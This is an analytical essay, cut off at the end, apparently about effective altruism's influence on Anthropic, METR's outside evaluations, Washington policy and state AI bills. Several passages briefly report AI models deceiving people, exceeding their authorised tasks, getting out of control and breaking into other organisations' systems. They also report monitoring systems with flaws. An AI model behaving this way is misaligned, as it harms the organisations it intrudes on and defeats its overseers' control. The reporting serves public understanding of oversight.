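GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They thought honesty was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour, and pointed out that the promise had always been conditional. From the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They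 argued that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway would get much less attention, and Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself.

Others were harsher. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a comment, reproduced by thezvi, that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. One critic on the EA Forum accused Karnofsky of shirking responsibility over government regulation. GovAI made this point more gently, arguing that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for strong rules.

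Karnofsky is persuasive about the pressure on staff but less so about what people had been led to expect. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a company that went ahead because of its rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Some of that survives in the requirement that Anthropic, if it releases a high-risk model, explain in a Risk Report how it compares with competitors and what it did to alert the public. But Karnofsky says he would now tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate risk.

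GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing an industry-wide retreat, though Anthropic's example may not have caused it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. This sounded rather like the old promise, but he gave no threshold or test for judging whether the company had kept the new one.

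### The "MisAnthropic" statement

The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy nonprofit, published a short statement titled "MisAnthropic". Its signers said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that served its interests. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signers. By 24 November, the Center's newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures.

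The complaint centred on the dropped pause commitment. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while it weakens earlier commitments, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, said Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public while boasting to investors about self-improving AI.

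The Center has received grants from Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky co-founded, yet it attacked his employer, Anthropic, just as the company's staff were about to become rich enough to fund much of the movement. That is hard to explain if EA is a single network controlling Anthropic, as some people describe it. Not every signature is evidence of a split among safety advocates, since Guillaume Verdon, for example, is a prominent voice for developing AI faster. The split is clearer between Hendrycks and Tegmark, who reject Anthropic's claim to be safe, and GovAI's researchers, who largely accept its reasons for revising the policy.

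The signers were judging Anthropic's conduct and had not tested its models. Anthropic's shares rose on the first day of trading despite the signers' statement.

### How outside evaluation works

Outside evaluators such as METR need a company's permission to check its claims against its internal data. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and said it had no formal agreement guaranteeing access. METR had much more access for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic showed it both the full and redacted drafts of a report on whether Claude models might sabotage the company's work. METR thought the pilot came closer to rigorous scrutiny, but wrote that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

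METR went further in 2026, with long visits to Anthropic and OpenAI on quite different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12 August to 29 October | 21 July to 11 August |
| Evaluators | METR | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up the company's research | The system that monitors the company's own AI agents |
| Access | Data on training, computing and unreleased models; about 15 staff interviews | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, using OpenAI's devices on its premises |
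| Full report | About 100 pages | 61 pages |
| Public version | The report, without most of the key evidence | A broad summary |
| Redactions | METR could disclose them and say which findings relied on them | The evaluators could not disclose them independently |

Anthropic invited METR to look at its data, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In conclusions published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one.

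Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. An individual can save a lot of time without speeding up the whole company by the same amount.

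Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

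His second reason is good, since publishing a recipe for faster AI would increase the danger METR was measuring. But either reason could explain any given cut, and outsiders can't tell which one does. McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so a founder with a very large shareholding oversees compliance with the safety policy.

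METR has no power to make Anthropic act on its findings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for automated research, which is met by a model that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR measured the doubling it reported against a later period, so that result does not show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. Under the 2026 policy, a company that crosses the threshold only has to pursue the relevant goals in its own roadmap. Three weeks after METR's report, Anthropic postponed its next training run, but no public evidence links the delay to METR's findings.

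Outsiders learned things from METR that they would not have learned from Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, as KSL reported, METR added that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had let METR see the evidence for both criticisms.

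External evaluators found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The terms at OpenAI were worse for the public because readers could not learn from the evaluators what the company had removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time. Companies also worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals, so they are likely to keep some control over what evaluators disclose.

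Employing more effective altruists doesn't seem to make a company more open to outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, in part because it worked with various external testers. Some of these are government bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The US center had found two new security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents. Government testers do not need donations, but they too rely on the companies for access.

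### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it makes significant use of free access to their models. Its donors include the Pew and Packard foundations, the UK AI Security Institute, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by TED. According to METR's account of its funding, it also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

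METR's rule on donations used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half of its funding. Anthropic's staff now have billions to give away, so under that rule METR could have received nearly half its budget from shareholders in a company it reviews.

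The new rule does not mention investors. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, among its supporters, and has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and Tallinn still owns shares. METR also takes money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, where a gift may be harder to trace to an employee who did not choose the recipient. There is no sign that any of this has softened METR's judgements. It criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice in 2026 and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

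Anthropic cites these conflicts as a reason it does not yet require outside reviews. Karnofsky says it wants reviewers who own no shares and have no other connection that might look like a conflict. Such people are scarce in a field with such close ties to Anthropic's staff. The company therefore requires outside review only if it has significantly redacted a report on a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams. It says it will try to arrange regular reviews before any are required. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create suitable reviewers by committing to work with them.

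Access is probably a bigger problem than money. METR can find other donors, but only Anthropic can let it see Anthropic's data, and a company that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewer back. METR's criticisms suggest that this risk has not silenced it so far. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without Anthropic's permission. Some of the proposed bills include audit requirements, which could also make companies less free to choose who checks them.

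### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception, and trouble keeping the model to its authorised tasks. OpenAI also paused the training of new models in late September after a series of incidents in which agents got out of control, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*.

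OpenAI clearly changed its decision, giving up a planned release in a fiercely competitive market and citing safety as the reason. Yet few of its leaders still had EA ties, and nobody has shown that effective altruists were among the researchers who raised the concerns.

OpenAI had plenty of reasons to stop that did not depend on EA. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and another model that deceived people and exceeded its instructions could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators. Altman had also just publicly promised to support a slower pace.

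Effective altruists can claim some indirect credit. The practice of testing a model against a written standard before release draws partly on METR's 2023 proposal, and EA donors paid for much of the independent research on deceptive AI. But OpenAI's founders worried about controlling AI before METR existed, and the company might well have developed similar tests without it. The case counts against the view that an AI company will put safety first only if effective altruists help run it. OpenAI stopped its release two months before Anthropic announced a comparable delay, and seven months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

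## Advisers in government, and the Trump administration's hostility

Governments move more slowly than OpenAI, whose managers could shelve a model within days. Most of the people who prepare government decisions are unelected. Members of the US Congress have small staffs and usually little technical training, so the one aide who understands AI may explain the subject to a senator, suggest which experts to invite and write the first draft of a bill. Advisers in the White House do much the same for a president. These aides and advisers have no vote, but their drafts can shape policy because a busy politician is more likely to amend a draft than start a new one.

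In 2017, Jason Matheny, who then worked at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, told an effective altruism forum that even people in "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". He went on to advise President Biden's White House on technology and national security, to run the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, and to serve briefly as one of Anthropic's trustees.

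Advisers keep this kind of influence only while the person in charge wants their advice. Effective altruists gained a good deal of access in Washington under Biden and lost most of it under Trump.

### The fellowships and the think tanks

Much of what is known about the network comes from a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, was at the centre of the network. Horizon recruits people who know about technology and pays their salaries while they work in government. A 1970 law allows this arrangement, which suits congressional offices because they get an expert without paying the salary.

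Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. By the time of the investigation, more than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to make companies get a government licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and to the two congressional committees with the most say over AI rules.

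The think tanks got far more money. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded, $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In April and May 2023 it gave RAND $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity, to spend as Matheny saw fit. Together with the first Horizon grant, these grants total about $115 million. Not all of the money paid for work on AI catastrophes, and CSET's spokesperson pointed out that some of the center's researchers emphasise the harm AI already does.

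RAND is the clearest example of what the access was for. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of AI. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

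### What the critics and the funders said

Politico reported that Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written a White House document on AI and civil rights, thought talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would legislate on AI only once before losing interest.

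Others objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write the industry's rules. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Open Philanthropy had close ties to the industry. Moskovitz had shares in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board at the time.

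Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policies, did not choose applicants for their views on AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that makes these denials a little less convincing. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but would not expect them to hold any particular worldview. The senators' offices mostly replied that senators make their own decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI.

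Stretton's description of the fellows as the industry's own staff goes too far. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his shares into philanthropy. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress, a policy that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed that June because it looked like "picking winners". That makes it less likely that the network was working for Anthropic. Raji's concern is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on what the advisers intended. She argued that licensing would protect large companies because few others could afford to comply. Levine thought that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden only the companies rich enough to build them.

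Politico's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, went further, describing "a small army" of adherents who were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. Soon afterwards, VentureBeat interviewed people in the field, some of whom disagreed. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials there had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that those officials were not being duped. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, did not find EA's ideas particularly helpful but denied that anyone could push an ideological agenda there.

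Congress never adopted licensing, which Alstott and Matheny had argued for and the critics most feared. Zwetsloot and many of the network's critics agreed that the network had grown because Washington lacked its own technical staff. Senators chose to take on the fellows as free experts and could ignore their advice.

### Biden's order and the British institute

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is the best candidate for a government decision that effective altruists changed. Among other things, it required companies training models with more than a set amount of computing power to tell the government about their plans and the results of their safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft the order and that its reporting requirements closely followed RAND's recommendations.

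If so, people with EA funding and, in Matheny's case, a long association with the movement helped write a rule that bound the largest AI companies, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a list of fellows. But the Biden administration had its own interest in the subject, and in July 2023 it had already persuaded seven companies to promise outside testing of their models. It could probably have asked for the results without RAND's help, though perhaps with a different threshold or a weaker duty to report.

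The order ran to more than 100 pages, with long sections on discrimination, privacy and jobs, so it gives little support to the fear that effective altruists would crowd out everything else. The advisers seem to have added their concerns to the administration's list without removing anyone else's.

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI, led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". That November, as Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. It recruited researchers to test companies' models for dangerous abilities.

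Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with EA "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but gave no count to support the claim. The institute could not regulate anyone, since it relied on companies to give it access. EA-affiliated people were involved, including Paul Christiano, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board. But Sunak had his own political reasons to want Britain to lead on AI safety, and he needed little persuading to fund a new body because he could do so without passing a law.

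When Labour won the election in July 2024, it kept the institute the previous government had created, and renamed it the AI Security Institute the following February. The Biden administration had created an American counterpart, where Christiano became head of AI safety in April 2024, giving up his place on Anthropic's Trust. The Trump administration also kept its institute but removed "safety" from the name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both governments seem to have wanted people who could test AI models, whatever they thought of those people's philosophy.

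### The channel breaks

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden issued it. Executive orders are a quick way to make policy because they need no vote in Congress, but a later president can revoke them without one too. The revocation also ended the order's reporting rules, including whatever RAND had contributed to them.

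The new administration also brought in people who saw the network as an opponent. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump made his "AI czar", used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the EA-linked organisations that he believed were pushing for tougher rules that would hurt American competitiveness. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Raji had raised a milder version of the same worry from the other side of politics two years earlier.

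In April 2026 Collin Burns looked set to lead CAISI, but he did not end up in charge. He had done well-regarded research on controlling AI systems at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, and the job called for that kind of knowledge. Anthropic was fighting the government in court that month, so his having worked there was probably at least as great an obstacle as anyone's philosophy. Under Biden, a background like his had been a qualification, as Christiano's appointment showed.

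Some people who wanted stricter rules had by then started looking for allies on the right. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The article traced the campaign's origins to effective altruists and quoted a claim that the movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover".

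In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the order to worry about the models' hacking abilities. The letter from Trump's supporters may have made the order easier to sign, but the letter asked for compulsory approval, which he did not grant.

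### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department in 2025, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions, which, as Singer describes them, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that could operate without human intervention.

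On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. That designation is meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of military systems, and the government had previously used it against companies tied to foreign adversaries. Other firms that work for the Pentagon might also have had to stop using Claude in that work. Anthropic sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, so the injunction gave the company only partial relief.

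Hegseth blamed effective altruism from the start. In a statement that Forlini quotes, he accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". But people who have never heard of EA also object to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and neither is among the movement's usual causes. OpenAI had few remaining ties to EA, yet Altman said its own agreement with the Pentagon, announced the same night, respected similar limits. EA may still have had an indirect influence, if the company Anthropic's leaders had built and the people they had hired made them readier to lose money over a principle, but this would be hard to prove.

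The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that Congress and the courts should set the limits on what the military may do. A supplier that adds its own limits can in effect veto a policy nobody elected it to make. Anthropic could reply that any company may choose what it sells, and that the government was free to buy from someone else. That reply is a good answer to the complaint about the contract and a better one to the designation, which punished Anthropic for refusing.

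### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In mid-September, days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. The post came from the account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The same account posted the clip. That week Trump called fears of AI a hoax and told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over".

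The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained began to circulate in the White House the following week. Singer gives its title as, roughly, "Effective Altruism: Opposition Research File". The adviser who wrote it was drafting it for Trump to read. He wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He also raised abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without tying any of these to Amodei, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried.

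Effective altruism was an easy target. About 70% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey leaned left, as Forlini notes, and they were mostly young, white, male and highly educated. Amodei was an even easier target. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between him and the president because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird".

The administration had an argument against slowing AI development as well as insults. If advanced AI determines which country is strongest, and China will not slow down, then an American slowdown gives the lead to an authoritarian rival. AI investment was also supporting economic growth and the stock market. The harms of a slowdown are large and fairly certain, whereas nobody can measure the probability of human extinction.

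Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, also criticised the AI safety movement as undemocratic. He compared it to Marxism-Leninism, Yáñez-Richards reported for the news agency EFE. Sankar wrote that the movement claims special knowledge of humanity's probable future, much as the revolutionary vanguard claimed to know where history was going. In his view, both concluded that a small enlightened group must restrain everyone else for their own good.

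Sankar's comparison is unfair to people who were asking elected governments to pass laws, but it fits parts of what Politico had described. A billionaire's foundation paid the salaries of congressional staff, and a RAND scientist circulated a plan to restrict an industry while asking people to keep his name off it. Skaggs, a Democrat, had objected to the lack of disclosure for much the same reason. The argument is weakest when applied to the people asking for a slowdown in September 2026. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whom Trump had once called a "super genius", all backed Amodei's call, and the four of them could not plausibly be described as a cell of effective altruists.

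Singer at first thought the Pentagon's post was satire. He asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can oppose doing good efficiently, and complains that Michael never explained what is dystopian about encouraging altruism. He writes that the memo's author dug up Singer's most controversial statements on unrelated ethical questions without showing that they had influenced the movement. He also cites a March Ipsos poll in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down, which would make that view much more mainstream than the memo's author suggested.

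Singer is persuasive about the memo and public opinion. He doesn't really answer the point about China, beyond accepting that no company or country wants to fall behind and that the difficulty is getting everyone to slow down together. He thinks the greatest danger is that Trump will make AI safety a partisan issue, as he did with climate change, and so rule out the global cooperation it needs.

By autumn, the public showed little sign of dividing in this way. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini reports that such fears seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The movement's leaders did not seem chastened either. According to Khaleej Times, Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that EA was now big enough to be "really influencing the world" and that people were noticing.

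### The White House accord

On Sunday 27 September, three days after Axios published its story about the memo, Trump and Amodei had a private dinner. On Tuesday 29 September, Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House and signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six of them: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft did not sign. Trump told reporters that Amodei "has been fantastic" and warned him to "be careful", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

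The companies agreed to four layers of control. Internal controls would monitor models' abilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team would make sure the controls worked. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" would check this separately, and a committee of independent directors would receive everyone's reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the companies and the administration agreed on in December.

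| Layer | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not enforceable. It provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" Still, he thought companies would find a public promise hard to ignore while calls for regulation were growing.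 Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, not including the United States, had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* points out that several of the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The accord matters more for companies that had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. It also showed a shift in the administration's position, because Trump endorsed outside assessments two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. Sacks had dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience", and the evaluators' ties to effective altruism had earlier threatened to rule them out altogether, Eastland reported.

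The four layers resemble the company safety policies that METR proposed in 2023, including the outside checks and the attention to biological weapons. This might suggest that EA's ideas had survived without its people. Without EA donors, there would also be fewer evaluators to hire.

Independent auditing is much older than effective altruism. Banks, manufacturers and public companies have long paid outsiders to test their controls, and Trump might well have borrowed the practice from them as an alternative to regulation. He had good reason to want one, because AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government website, and more than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who favoured stricter limits on AI, with midterm elections five weeks away. AI companies were also asking for outside assessment. EA's contribution most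 likely reached the White House through them, since their executives had spent three years working with evaluators and could offer Trump something they already knew how to do.

Effective altruists had not lost all access, either. Some of the groups likely to carry out the reviews had already met CAISI's staff, though they may not get the work. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so they could not hire it on ordinary commercial terms, and firms that sell audits will be eager to do the reviews instead. Avani Desai, who runs one of those firms, said the deal had a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. But without some such standard, a company can choose an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise.

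The officials overseeing the accord are unlikely to favour evaluators with EA ties. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, whose account had posted the slogan against effective altruism, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers, and expects to examine METR too, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. Ferguson began the inquiry before the Hugging Face incident became public, and there is no evidence that METR's connections prompted it. But companies choosing an auditor by 31 December might prefer one that the government isn't investigating.

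## Bills in California, New York and Congress

A company that breaks its promises under the White House accord faces no penalty. Legislators can write penalties into law, and since 2024 groups with ties to effective altruism have pressed them to do so. California and New York now have laws on frontier AI, both much weaker than their backers' original bills. Congress has passed no such law, but in 2025 the Senate refused to block states from passing their own.

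### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Outside groups in California can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and campaign for it. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors had ties to EA donors. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Encode Justice, a youth group since renamed Encode AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, grew out of campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies, and had no obvious connection to EA.

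The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a little beyond the largest models of the time. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model's weights from theft, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. A company could therefore have been sued for releasing a dangerous model even if it had followed its own safety plan.

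Wiener first proposed a new state agency to supervise developers, who would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In July 2024 Anthropic asked him to drop the agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and in August he accepted many of its requests. The amended bill dropped the agency and the penalty for perjury, and it let the attorney general seek damages for careless safety practices only once they had caused harm or an imminent threat. It required developers to take "reasonable care", an easier standard to meet than the original "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

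Dario Amodei then wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Anthropic had therefore weakened the movement's most ambitious bill and then given it lukewarm support. A charitable reading is that Anthropic sought the amendments to give the bill a better chance of becoming law.

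California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which could give people a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models did just as much damage. This was probably not his main objection, because a year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He had also heard objections from investors, from Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, and from the tech industry, which pays a good deal of California's taxes.

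### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic trustee. Their June 2025 report favoured making companies disclose more about their models, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow it.

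Encode AI and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53. The third sponsor was now the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy and run Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. The sponsors' ties to EA were therefore at least as strong as in 2024, but they asked for much less. SB 53 did not require developers to take reasonable care or to be able to shut a model down, and it did not ban the release of unreasonably risky models. A summer draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

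The remaining provisions mostly concerned information. Large developers must publish their safety policies and follow them, disclose risk analyses, share some internal assessments with the state in confidence, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, saying that it preferred federal rules but that AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Newsom signed it on the anniversary of his veto.

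The leading companies were already doing much of this voluntarily, which made the law easier for them to accept. Amodei had given a decent reason to require it anyway. In a newspaper article that June, he argued that companies might have less incentive to disclose their practices as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. That argument looks stronger now that Anthropic has dropped its own commitment to pause, which it did in February 2026.

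But SB 53 would not have prevented that change, because it lets each company decide what its safety policy contains and revise it later. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He worries that a less scrupulous company could give the state one set of rules and follow another.

### The RAISE Act before and after signature

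New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, and Alex Bores, an assembly member who soon afterwards ran for Congress, wrote the bill, and Encode AI campaigned for it. The bill included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which SB 1047 had contained and SB 53 left out.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, and used the time to negotiate. She first proposed replacing most of its text with California's law. In December she signed the bill after agreeing with lawmakers on a compromise much closer to California's law than to the bill they had passed. The legislature amended the law in 2026 to match that agreement.

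| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
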